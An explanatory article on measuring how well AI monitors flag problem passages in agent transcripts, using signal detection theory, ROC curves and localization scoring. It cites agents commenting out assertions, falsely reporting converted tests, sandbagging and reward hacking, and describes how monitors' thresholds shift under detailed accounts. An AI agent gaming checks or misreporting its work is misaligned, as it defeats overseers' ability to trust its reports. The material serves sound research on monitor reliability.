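# Measuring response bias and localization skill in AI monitors that flag text spans

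## What a span-flagging monitor does and how it can be wrong

A span-flagging monitor is an AI model that reads another AI system's output and points to the passages that look wrong or harmful. Developers use these monitors because AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, produce more text than people can read. When METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated a hacking incident in 2026, it had about 1,300 agent transcripts to review, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on having other models analyse the transcripts, and warned that those models may have made errors that its own staff had not caught.

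A monitor's score depends on how well it distinguishes bad text from sound text, how readily it raises a flag, and whether its flags land on the right passage. Signal detection theory, which has its roots in wartime radar, measures the first two separately. Free-response analysis, developed for auditory detection and diagnostic imaging, also accounts for where the flags land.

### The task

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug and convert a project's tests to a new format. The bug trips an assertion, a line of code that halts the program when a condition fails. The agent's transcript has 40 messages. In message 9, the agent installs a software package it needs. In message 14, it comments out the assertion, so the program no longer halts there, but the bug remains. In message 38, it reports that it has converted the tests, although it deleted one it could not convert.

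Both lapses resemble cases in real logs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found OpenAI's o4-mini commenting out an assertion when it was supposed to make the assertion unnecessary. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) shows an agent that claimed to have converted its tests after removing one of them.

The monitor reads the transcript and marks message 9 with a rating of 3 out of 10 and message 14 with a rating of 8. It could have returned more marks or none. With a threshold of 5, the human overseer sees only the mark on message 14.

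A document is the unit that the monitor reads, which here is the transcript but could also be a single answer or a reasoning trace. A true span is a passage that the reference labels identify as a problem, in this case messages 14 and 38. A mark is a passage that the monitor flags, and its rating is its confidence or severity score. The threshold is the lowest rating at which the monitor reports a mark. Radiologists do the same job on images. *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (2025) analyses studies in which each reader records every suspicious location and gives it a confidence score, and a patient with at least one lesion counts as positive.

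CAISI's tool for finding cheating in evaluation transcripts works similarly. Three reviewer models each receive a rubric, the transcript and some information about the intended solution. For each kind of cheating it detects, a model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. Human reviewers at CAISI use the message numbers to check the detections in the transcript. CAISI published only detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

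Monitors now check reasoning, code, factual claims and agent actions:

- **Reasoning.** In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), models look for flaws in other models' reasoning traces.
- **Code.** OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to code) a day by October 2025, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025).
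- **Factual claims.** Ismay and Smith (2026), in *The Monday Morning Agent*, give a second agent the job of checking the evidence, numbers and wording of an AI-written football analysis.
- **Agent actions.** Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a monitor that approves or denies actions outside an agent's sandbox, the restricted area in which it may work freely. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720 and denied 7.

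AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers run internally (monika_j and Hobbhahn, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, 2026).

Not all of these monitors return passages, but one current test, AgentMonBench, requires both a judgement and a location. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built it from software-engineering tasks. One part uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor must name the decision the user ought to check and cite the paragraphs or tool results that bear on it, and the benchmark scores the two separately. Its labels are careful but still depend on judgement, and human reviewers reached final agreement on 93 of 100 sessions.

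### Whole documents and passages

If we ignore location, the monitor's output is a yes or no for the whole document, and four outcomes are possible. Flagging a flawed document is a hit, and not flagging it is a miss. Flagging a clean document is a false alarm, and not flagging it is a correct pass.

Under this scoring, the monitor in the example gets a hit because the transcript contains problems and the monitor raised a flag. But it never marked message 38, so it missed a second problem, and the four outcomes don't capture this miss. Lowering the threshold to 3 would include the mark on message 9, which is a stray mark, meaning it matches no true span. This wouldn't change the outcome either, because the document already counts as a hit.

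A worse case is a monitor that marks only message 9, with a rating of 8. The flag is correct, but for the wrong reason. A human who opens message 9, finds an ordinary package installation and closes the file will miss both problems, yet the evaluation counts the flag as a hit.

Monitors often flag the wrong location when a mistake takes time to show. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents a tool that tries to identify the earliest decisive error in a failed coding run. The tool picked the right step in 54–57% of cases when the error lay in the middle of the run, but in only 19–26% when it lay in the first fifth. In many of the tool's misses, the agent had committed to a bad plan early, and the tool picked a later step where the plan first became visible. *OpenClawBench* (2026) instructs annotators to label the earliest recoverable step at which someone could plausibly have prevented the trouble, so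 a monitor that marks the symptom would be wrong by that standard. The matching rule determines how close a mark must be to a true span, and different rules give different scores.

### Rates, and what the base rate does to them

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 contain a problem.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed documents | 16 hits | 4 misses | 20 |
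| Clean documents | 49 false alarms | 931 correct passes | 980 |

The hit rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of flawed documents that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean documents that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The base rate is the share of documents that contain a problem, here 2%.

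These figures are realistic. Hall and Thompson reran a METR test in which AI auditors read agent transcripts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught around 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. They caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent tries to cheat on the task. Zhang found a base rate for severe overselling, in which an agent overstates what it has achieved, of 1.8% of sessions in a public collection and 0.1% of sessions from her own organisation. A language model counted these cases, so the rates are also a monitor's output. A false-alarm rate of 1% could account for more than half of a measured 1.8%, which is presumably why Zhang took particular care to avoid false positives among severe cases.

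The hit rate and the false-alarm rate each describe one kind of document, so the mix of documents does not change them. Precision does change. With base rate b, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F,

precision = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F).

If H stays at 80% and F at 5%, the monitor's precision falls as the base rate b falls. Precision is 94% when b is 50%, 25% when b is 2%, and under 2% when b is 0.1%, which means about sixty false alarms for every hit. Many benchmarks contain flawed and clean items in equal numbers. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, pairs each of 1,505 instances of misbehaviour with a benign one. This is a sensible way to estimate H and F, but precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision in use.

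A span-flagging monitor is also more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer document, because it flags the whole document if any one passage clears the threshold. If it wrongly marks 2% of sound passages, independently of one another, it will flag about 45% of clean documents that have 30 passages. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found this sort of accumulation when monitors had to judge a reasoning trace step by step, before its conclusion. Specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, ranged from 0.967 for fable-5 to 0.178 for deepseek-v4flash, which raised false alarms on about 82% of sound traces.

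### The ROC curve and the area under it

Each threshold gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, together called an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds. Evaluators can use it on any texts they can sort into flawed and clean. For instance, *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) uses it on translated segments, sorted into those with no errors and those with at least one.

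Drawing the ROC curve for a span-flagging monitor requires a single rating for each document. A simple convention is to use the highest rating among the document's marks, or zero if it has none. Suppose three flawed documents have ratings of 9, 6 and 3, and four clean ones have 7, 4, 2 and 1. If every document rated at or above the threshold is flagged, a threshold of 8 catches one flawed document and no clean ones. A threshold of 5 catches two flawed documents and wrongly flags one clean one, and a threshold of 3 catches all three and wrongly flags two. A monitor that guessed would follow the diagonal, where the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate.

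The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes all this in one number, which is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed document has a higher rating than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. The example has twelve flawed–clean pairs. The flawed document rated 9 outranks all four clean ones, the one rated 6 outranks three, and the one rated 3 outranks two. That makes nine of the twelve pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

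Some AI monitors do not score far above that. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites Advani's work on false success, in which an agent's run looks successful but is not. Advani tried five AI judges with five prompting strategies, and no combination exceeded an AUC of 0.65. Even the best combination would rank a false success and a real one in the wrong order about a third of the time.

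A high AUC does not guarantee good results at the threshold in use. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compared monitors built on the models Astra and Gemini with an alarm for a class of actions that the operator specifies in advance. The monitors had a higher AUC than the alarm, 0.96 against 0.90, but at the operating point under comparison their precision was 0.72 and 0.74, while the alarm's was 0.98. AUC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would choose, whereas precision depends on the one that is set. The monitors also had less information, because their prompts left out the agent's call. When the call was included, both reached 0.98.

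### Why accuracy and recall mislead

Accuracy, the share of all documents that a monitor classifies correctly, is the most familiar score but one of the least useful here. The monitor in the table classifies 947 of 1,000 documents correctly (94.7%), while a monitor that never flags anything would classify 980 correctly (98.0%).

Recall fails in the opposite direction, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) tested such a monitor on a document-processing system. It fired on every run, whether or not the run contained errors, with an average of 45.7 findings per run. The monitor had detected a real defect, since the system was treating every document as an invoice, but it could not tell clean runs from faulty ones.

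A milder version of the same problem can reverse a ranking of monitors. Suppose monitor A flags 90% of flawed documents and 85% of clean ones, while monitor B flags 60% of flawed documents and 20% of clean ones. A ranks higher on recall, but its two rates differ by only five points, so a flag from A is almost no evidence that a document is flawed. B's rates differ by 40 points, so it separates flawed documents from clean ones fairly well.

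### Three quantities to separate

Two monitors can differ in skill, in how readily they flag, or in both. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point about a single judge, whose accuracy can shift because it has become better at telling good work from bad or because it has become more suspicious. These two causes call for opposite design changes. Across the 22 monitors in AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues found that those with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). Differences in how readily the monitors flag probably explain part of this pattern, but the correlation is only moderate, so the monitors may also differ in skill.

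Discriminability is how far apart flawed and clean items lie on the monitor's scale of evidence. Signal detection theory measures it with a statistic called d'. The threshold is how much evidence the monitor needs before it flags an item, and the theory measures it with the criterion, c. Localization is whether the marks fall on the true spans. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave it out and test only whether a monitor detects misbehaviour somewhere in the text. Scores for whole documents cannot measure localization, because moving every mark to a random passage of the same document, with all ratings unchanged, would not change the monitor's hit rate, false-alarm rate or AUC.

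## Separating discriminability from response bias

Signal detection theory converts a monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate into d', which measures discriminability, and c, which measures response bias. The conversion assumes a simple model of how a monitor reaches a verdict.

### Two distributions and a threshold

The model assumes that every judgement contains noise. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the idea to Gustav Fechner's nineteenth-century work on perception. A 20-gram weight usually feels heavier than an 18-gram one, but the feeling varies from lift to lift, and sometimes the lighter weight feels heavier. Someone who then picks the wrong weight is reporting what they felt rather than guessing.

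Suppose a monitor reads a document and reduces its evidence that the document is flawed to a single number, x. Clean documents give low values on average, but some look suspicious, for instance because an agent had a good reason to delete a file. Flawed documents give higher values on average, though a well-hidden flaw may barely raise x. In the standard model, x has a normal distribution (a bell curve) for each kind of document, with the same standard deviation for both. The scale is arbitrary, so we can set the mean for clean documents to 0 and use the standard deviation as the unit. The mean for flawed documents is then d'.

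The monitor flags every document whose evidence exceeds a threshold k. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of the clean curve above k, and the hit rate, H, is the share of the flawed curve above k. Raising k lowers both. H can rise while FA falls only if the curves overlap less.

We use a function called z to get from the rates back to the curves. For any share p, z(p) is the point on a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has a share p of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) ≈ 1. The curve is symmetric, so z(1 − p) = −z(p). In Excel the function is NORM.S.INV.

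A share 1 − FA of the clean curve lies below k, which means that k = z(1 − FA) = −z(FA). The flawed curve has the same shape but sits d' further to the right, and a share 1 − H of it lies below k, so k − d' = −z(H). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d' = z(H) − z(FA).

The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the two means, d'/2, to the threshold:

c = k − d'/2 = −(z(H) + z(FA))/2.

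When c is 0, the monitor misses flawed documents at the same rate as it wrongly flags clean ones. A negative c means the monitor has a bias toward flagging, and a positive c means it has a bias against flagging.

Published figures do not all follow this convention. An exercise in WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online tutorial, gives a criterion of 0.71 for an observer with a hit rate of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.24, but this is k, the distance from the mean of the noise. The same observer's c is −0.10, which is slightly lax, so reading 0.71 as c would wrongly suggest a strict observer. The meaning of the sign also depends on which response counts as a hit. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies d' and c to 14 AI judges and counts accepting a correct answer as a hit. A positive c there means that a judge is reluctant to accept answers, which for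 a monitor would be a readiness to flag.

### Two monitors with the same skill

Monitor X flags 80% of flawed documents and 20% of clean ones. Since z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.20) = −0.84, its d' is 1.68 and its c is 0. Monitor Y flags 95% of flawed documents and 48.5% of clean ones. Here z(0.95) = 1.64 and z(0.485) = −0.04, so d' is again 1.68, but c is −0.80.

Y catches more flawed documents than X only because it flags more documents overall. In a batch of 1,000 documents with 20 flawed ones, Y finds 19 and X finds 16, but Y also raises about 475 false alarms, compared with 196 for X. Lowering X's threshold by 0.80 standard deviations would produce the same result, so a developer who wanted the three extra hits would have no reason to replace X with Y.

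Applying the formulas to monitors A and B from the previous section gives A a d' of 0.25 and a c of −1.16, and B a d' of 1.09 and a c of 0.29. A's higher recall therefore came from its very low threshold.

Confusing discriminability with response bias leads people to the wrong remedy. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as their work shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, so measures meant to sharpen the inspectors' perception would fail. In radiology, a 1949 report showed that doctors sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which went unexplained until researchers found that differences in response bias were partly responsible. Radiologists were then told to read all images with a low threshold and re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

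Language models show the same pattern. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on a benchmark that tests decisions about when to call a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models distinguish cases that need the tool from those that don't about equally well, but need opposite adjustments, though the value of the criterion c depends on the benchmark's mix of examples.

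### Rates of 0 and 1

The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens easily when a cautious monitor meets a small test set. The log-linear correction avoids it by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of flawed documents and to the number of clean ones:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (flawed documents + 1)

FA = (false alarms + 0.5) / (clean documents + 1)

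Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared this rule with a common alternative that changes only rates of 0 and 1. The alternative replaces them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. In simulated experiments with 20 to 400 trials, the log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d', while the alternative could underestimate or overestimate it. Both did badly when the observer said yes on nearly every trial. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the alternative gave an average estimate of only 0.56. Brown and White later made a similar recommendation, to add between 0.25 and 0.5 to every response count.

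A correction makes d' finite, but it can't supply the missing information. Suppose a monitor catches 40 of 50 flawed documents and raises no false alarms on 50 clean ones. Its corrected d' is 3.15, but it would be 3.91 if the monitor had raised no false alarms on 500 clean documents. When a monitor has no observed false alarms, much of its d' therefore comes from the size of the test set, and comparing two such monitors makes sense only if they were tested on the same number of clean documents.

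### Other scores and the threshold

Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Balanced accuracy averages the hit rate and the share of clean documents that the monitor passes. It equals (J + 1)/2, so the two measures always rank monitors in the same order. Neither depends on the base rate, but both change with the threshold. The table shows X and Y alongside a third monitor, Z, which has the same d' but a strict threshold. The last column assumes that 2% of documents are flawed.

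| Monitor | H | FA | d' | c | AUC | J | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.95 | 0.485 | 1.68 | −0.80 | 0.88 | 0.465 | 0.73 | 4% |
| X | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 8% |
| Z | 0.515 | 0.05 | 1.68 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.465 | 0.73 | 17% |

Under the standard model, J peaks at c = 0 and falls on both sides. Ranking monitors by J or balanced accuracy therefore favours those whose thresholds happen to lie near the midpoint. The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how serious each kind of error is, so it may not be near the midpoint.

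J stays the same at every threshold only if the ROC curve is a straight line parallel to the diagonal. Wixted points out that every accuracy score calculated from a single pair of rates implies some theory of the evidence. In the usual theory behind J, evidence is either present or absent. This seems a poor description of a monitor that can rate one passage as slightly suspicious and another as highly suspicious.

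There is still a good case for using J to choose an AI judge that will compare how often different models misbehave, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends both J and balanced accuracy for this purpose. If a share x of a model's answers is bad, a judge with hit rate H and false-alarm rate FA flags a share H·x + FA·(1 − x). The true difference between two models is therefore multiplied by H − FA, which is J. With a J of 0.6, a gap of 10 percentage points looks like a gap of 6. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked the models in 75% of 100,000 simulated contests among three judges, compared with 68% for accuracy.

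But this argument takes each judge's threshold as fixed. In one of their real cases, judge A caught 76% of violations with 15% false alarms, and judge B caught 57% with 8%. J is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B. I calculate a smaller gap in d', at about 1.75 for A and 1.6 for B. Moving B's threshold to match A's would close roughly two-thirds of the gap in J, and with only 83 violations in the set, sampling error could account for the rest.

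AUC does not depend on any one threshold, so it does not show where the monitor's threshold lies. Under the standard model it equals Φ(d'/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, gives the share of the normal curve below a point. For X, Y and Z that is 0.88. An evaluator who has ratings can also compute AUC directly from their ranking, without assuming normal curves. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove that, at a fixed error rate, AUC depends only on the share of errors caught, averaged over every possible review budget from checking nothing to checking everything, so a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. In one of their experiments, two ways of scoring the same answers had statistically indistinguishable AUCs, but one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors with a 5% budget.

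### When flawed documents vary more than clean ones

The standard model assumes that the curves for flawed and clean documents have the same spread. This may be wrong for monitors, because flaws range from blatant to nearly invisible, while clean documents may be more alike. If so, d' changes with the threshold too.

Suppose the clean curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the flawed curve has mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5. With the threshold at 0, the monitor flags 50% of clean documents and 91% of flawed ones, and the formula gives a d' of 1.33. With the threshold at 1, the rates are 16% and 75%, and d' is 1.67. With the threshold at 2, they are 2.3% and 50%, and d' is 2.00. The monitor appears more skilled as it becomes stricter, although the two curves have not changed.

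An evaluator can detect this by plotting z(H) against z(FA) for several thresholds. The plot, called a z-ROC, is a straight line if both curves are normal. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation of the clean curve divided by that of the flawed curve. Equal spreads give a slope of 1, and the example gives 1/1.5, or 0.67. The measure d_a then takes the place of d':

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · (z(H) − s·z(FA)).

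In the example, d_a is 1.57 at all three thresholds. When s is 1, d_a equals d'. The relation to AUC also holds for d_a, with AUC = Φ(d_a/√2).

### Cacioli's test with language models

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted the unequal-variance model to three small language models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base, which has had no instruction tuning. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its next token, for 168,000 trials in total. Correct answers counted as signals and wrong answers as noise, and the evidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

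The slope of the z-ROC was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set, and Cacioli reports a range of 0.52 to 0.84. This means the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. The slope is typically about 0.80 in studies of human recognition memory, and the slopes for the two instruction-tuned models were mostly well below that. The size of the effect is uncertain because the slope and the ratio of spreads in the fitted model should be equal, but for Llama-3-8B-Base they were 0.78 and 1.17. A ratio above 1 would mean that the wrong answers varied more. The distributions were probably not quite normal. The paper's formula for d_a also multiplies z(H) by s, which does not fit its definition of s. The formula given above follows from Stanislaw and Todorov.

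Temperature changed more than the threshold, contrary to Cacioli's main hypothesis that it would change only the threshold, as rewards and penalties do in experiments on people. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, c moved from about −2.9 towards −1.4, AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, and the answers got worse. Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy on one question set, for example, fell from 59% to 34%. A human subject sees the same stimulus whatever the rewards, but a language model may write a different answer at a different temperature, which changes both the evidence and the answer being judged. Instruction tuning came closer to changing only the threshold, since the two Llama models differed by 0.48 in c but by only 0.06 in d_a.

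The direction of the temperature effect may depend on the model. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reanalysed the same runs and added Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. As temperature increased from 0.3 to 1.0, d' rose for Mistral but fell for Gemma. How the evidence is binned also matters. Mistral's AUC was 0.71, the lowest of three models, in the first study, which used 20 equal-width bins, some nearly empty. It was 0.86, the highest of four, in the second, which used bins with equal numbers of answers. Mistral's d' was 1.60 in the second study, compared with a d_a of 1.97 in the first. Cacioli attributes this gap to the equal-variance assumption, but d_a was already down to between 1.45 and 1.59 in the first study's own check with equal-count bins, so the bins may explain most of the gap.

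Both studies test question answering and use a model's confidence in its own answer as the evidence. A monitor reads a document that someone else wrote, which stays the same at every temperature. Its written reasoning may still change from run to run, so temperature could also affect its discriminability, but these experiments don't test that. Log-probability also partly measures how natural an answer sounds. When Cacioli had the models score reference answers alongside their own mistakes, d_a was close to 0 in most conditions because the mistakes were more fluent. With randomly chosen wrong answers, d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4. A monitor that used log-probability this way might well miss a fluent error.

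### Getting graded ratings

Slopes, d_a and AUC all require ratings. A scale with r levels gives r − 1 thresholds and so r − 1 points on the ROC curve. There are three common ways to get such ratings from a language model.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a number, but models use only a small part of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up 78–92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Thresholds of 96 and 99 may therefore select exactly the same documents. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than a scale from 0 to 100, and a scale from 0 to 5 was the worst.

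A second method is to read the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens just before it writes "yes" or "no". Gulati and Wunder divide the total probability of the tokens that mean yes by the total for yes and no. This gives a continuous score, and they call the written verdict a "one-bit degradation" of it. The method needs access to token probabilities, and the result depends on where one reads them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared this score with stated confidence while holding the answers fixed. Changing the text before the answer shifted the gap between the two methods by about as much as the gap itself.

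The same idea works for a numerical score. An evaluator can average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On one benchmark, the most likely scores tied in 17% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. Having the model write out its reasoning before scoring narrowed the distribution and often made the judgements worse. The study tested older models on general text quality, and a monitor that must follow a long transcript may need the reasoning more than the finer scale.

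The third method is to run the monitor several times and count the flags. Five runs take five times as much compute and give at most six levels, from no flags to five. In practice the runs mostly agree. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade students' answers and found that 89.5% of five-run votes were unanimous. They also compared how well confidence from each of the three methods predicted whether a grade was right. For the four larger models, the average AUC over three data sets was about 0.64 for token probability, 0.63 for stated confidence and 0.55 for repeated runs. Stated confidence was the best calibrated, meaning its values came closest to the actual share of correct grades. An ROC curve depends only on the ranking, so token probability and stated confidence are about equally good for plotting one.

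These AUCs are low partly because they measure whether a model can tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones, which is harder than detecting flaws. To get a rating for flaws, an evaluator must combine the model's confidence with its verdict. For example, a monitor that calls one document flawed and another sound, each with 90% confidence, has rated the first 0.9 and the second 0.1. With span-flagging monitors, every document without a mark gets a rating of zero, so the ROC curve has no points beyond the one at which the monitor reports all its marks. Asking for a separate rating of the whole document would fill in the rest of the curve.

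A monitor that returns only yes or no gives a single point on the ROC curve, and many curves pass through any one point. At its strictest threshold, the earlier monitor with unequal spreads flags 50% of flawed documents and 2.3% of clean ones. A monitor with equal spreads and a d' of 2.00 could have the same rates, and collecting more yes/no verdicts at those thresholds would not help distinguish the two. If both thresholds were lowered until each monitor flagged half of all clean documents, the equal-spread monitor would miss about 2% of flawed documents and the unequal-spread monitor about 9%.

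## What shifts an AI monitor's threshold

When a developer changes a monitor's prompt, context or weights, the monitor may start to flag more or less. Its threshold, its discriminability, or both may have changed. Comparing the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (FA) before and after the change, on the same kinds of document, can show which. If only the threshold moved, z(H) and z(FA) shift by the same amount, so the threshold measure c changes while the discriminability measure d' stays the same.

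Showing that d' stayed the same is harder than showing that c moved. Both measures combine z(H) and z(FA), but c halves the result, so the standard error of a change in d' is twice that of a change in c when the two rates come from separate sets of documents. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses damaged buildings from images, calls a change a pure criterion shift if d' moves by at most 0.10 and c by more than 0.10. For a monitor with an 80% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, measuring a change in d' to within 0.10 would take about 3,100 flawed and 3,100 clean documents per condition, or fewer if both conditions share documents. Many experiments are much smaller and may find no significant change in d' even when it moved moderately.

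### Accounts of the work under review

Agents often explain how they reached an answer. A detailed explanation might make a monitor more likely to accept the answer, or it might give the monitor more claims to dispute. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues tested which happens.

They wrote 19 tasks, such as finding the best French restaurant in Nashville that does well on budget, food and service. The monitor saw several restaurants, excerpts from customer reviews, and an assistant's recommendation, which was either correct or broke exactly one of the criteria. One excerpt always revealed the violation. The recommendation came with one of four levels of procedural detail:

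- no account at all
- a four-step summary
- a walkthrough of every criterion
- the same walkthrough plus a claim to have double-checked one criterion, which was false whenever the recommendation was wrong

In half the trials, each excerpt also had a label naming the restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgments.

The monitors rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations when there was no account and 100% at the two most detailed levels, and in 98% of these rejections they named the criterion that the recommendation had broken. But they also rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts became more detailed. Without labels, the false-alarm rate of qwen3-next-80b rose from 58% with no account to 96% at the most detailed level. It rose from 53% to 75% for minimax-m2.5 and from 37% to 58% for gemma-3-27b, but much less for two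 Claude Opus models (22% to 30% and 26% to 37%). Length alone probably isn't the cause, because the longest account produced no more false alarms than the second longest.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the threshold moved and discriminability did not. Pooled over the five models, c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while d' went from 2.42 to 2.68. However, the steady d' depends on very few misses. Without labels, the monitors missed 4 of 285 wrong recommendations when there was no account and none when there was a detailed one. After the log-linear correction, z(H) rose from 2.15 to 2.92, which offset the rise in false alarms. If the monitors had missed four again, d' would have dropped to 1.9. With no misses in 285 trials, the true miss rate could be anything up to about 1%, so d' could be as low as 2.1, and the data put no upper limit on it.

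The problem is worse for single models. The reported figures imply that qwen3-next-80b caught all 57 wrong recommendations both with no account and with the most detailed one. Its z(H) is therefore 2.38 in both conditions, the highest value the correction allows for 57 trials. When z(H) is fixed, a rise in false alarms lowers both c and d', and it lowers d' by twice as much. The model's c fell from −1.29 to −2.05, and its d' fell from about 2.2 to 0.7.

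Suppose this model's true miss rate was 1% with no account. A pure threshold shift would cut it to about 1 in 17,000, whereas a loss of discriminability that raised only false alarms would leave it at 1%. Either way, 57 trials would probably contain no misses. Subtler errors would lower the hit rate from its ceiling and make it possible to tell the two explanations apart. They would also test whether a confident account could lead a monitor to overlook an error it has to search for. This experiment could not test that because the monitor could always see the disconfirming review.

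Adding labels removed part of the effect. At the most detailed level, labels cut false alarms from 96% to 65% for qwen3-next-80b, from 75% to 54% for minimax-m2.5 and from 58% to 30% for gemma-3-27b. About 60% of the reasons the monitors gave for rejecting correct work without labels were that they couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described, and this reason disappeared once labels were added. Chen and colleagues treat this as part of the criterion shift, but it seems better described as a gain in discriminability, because false alarms fell while hits stayed near the ceiling. A label, like a reference answer, gives the monitor information it needs to tell correct work from incorrect work.

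Even with labels, false alarms rose with the level of detail, from 25% to 65% for qwen3-next-80b. This remaining rise is more plausibly a threshold shift, since about half of the stated reasons amounted to treating an unconfirmed criterion as a failed one. An operator could not easily use the model's confidence to correct for it afterwards, because qwen3-next-80b reported an average confidence of 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

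### Prompts that ask for evidence

A span-flagging monitor has to point to a passage, and this requirement can itself change how readily it flags. AutoMonitor-Bench allows a test of this. Its 3,010 samples cover safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in its task. For four of their 22 monitors, Yang and colleagues published miss rates and false-alarm rates under three prompts. The direct prompt asks only whether there is misbehaviour. The evidence prompt also asks for exact quotations, a category and a severity. The few-shot prompt is the direct one with some labelled examples added. The published rates give these values:

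| Monitor | d', direct | d', evidence | d', few-shot | c, direct | c, evidence | c, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.05 | −0.34 | −0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.16 | −0.36 | −0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.33 | −0.34 | −0.84 | −0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.08 | −0.12 | −0.24 | 0.01 |

Asking for evidence moved c toward flagging in all four monitors, although the prompt included instructions to be conservative and to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. Yang and colleagues suggest that this request encourages over-interpretation. The prompt may also have widened the task, since it covered "misbehavior-driven features" that could reduce safety or reliability as well as misbehaviour itself. Only Qwen3-14B had a clear rise in d'. It fell slightly in the other three monitors, and sampling error and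 rounding could explain much of those falls. Labelled examples moved c toward flagging in two monitors and away from it in the other two.

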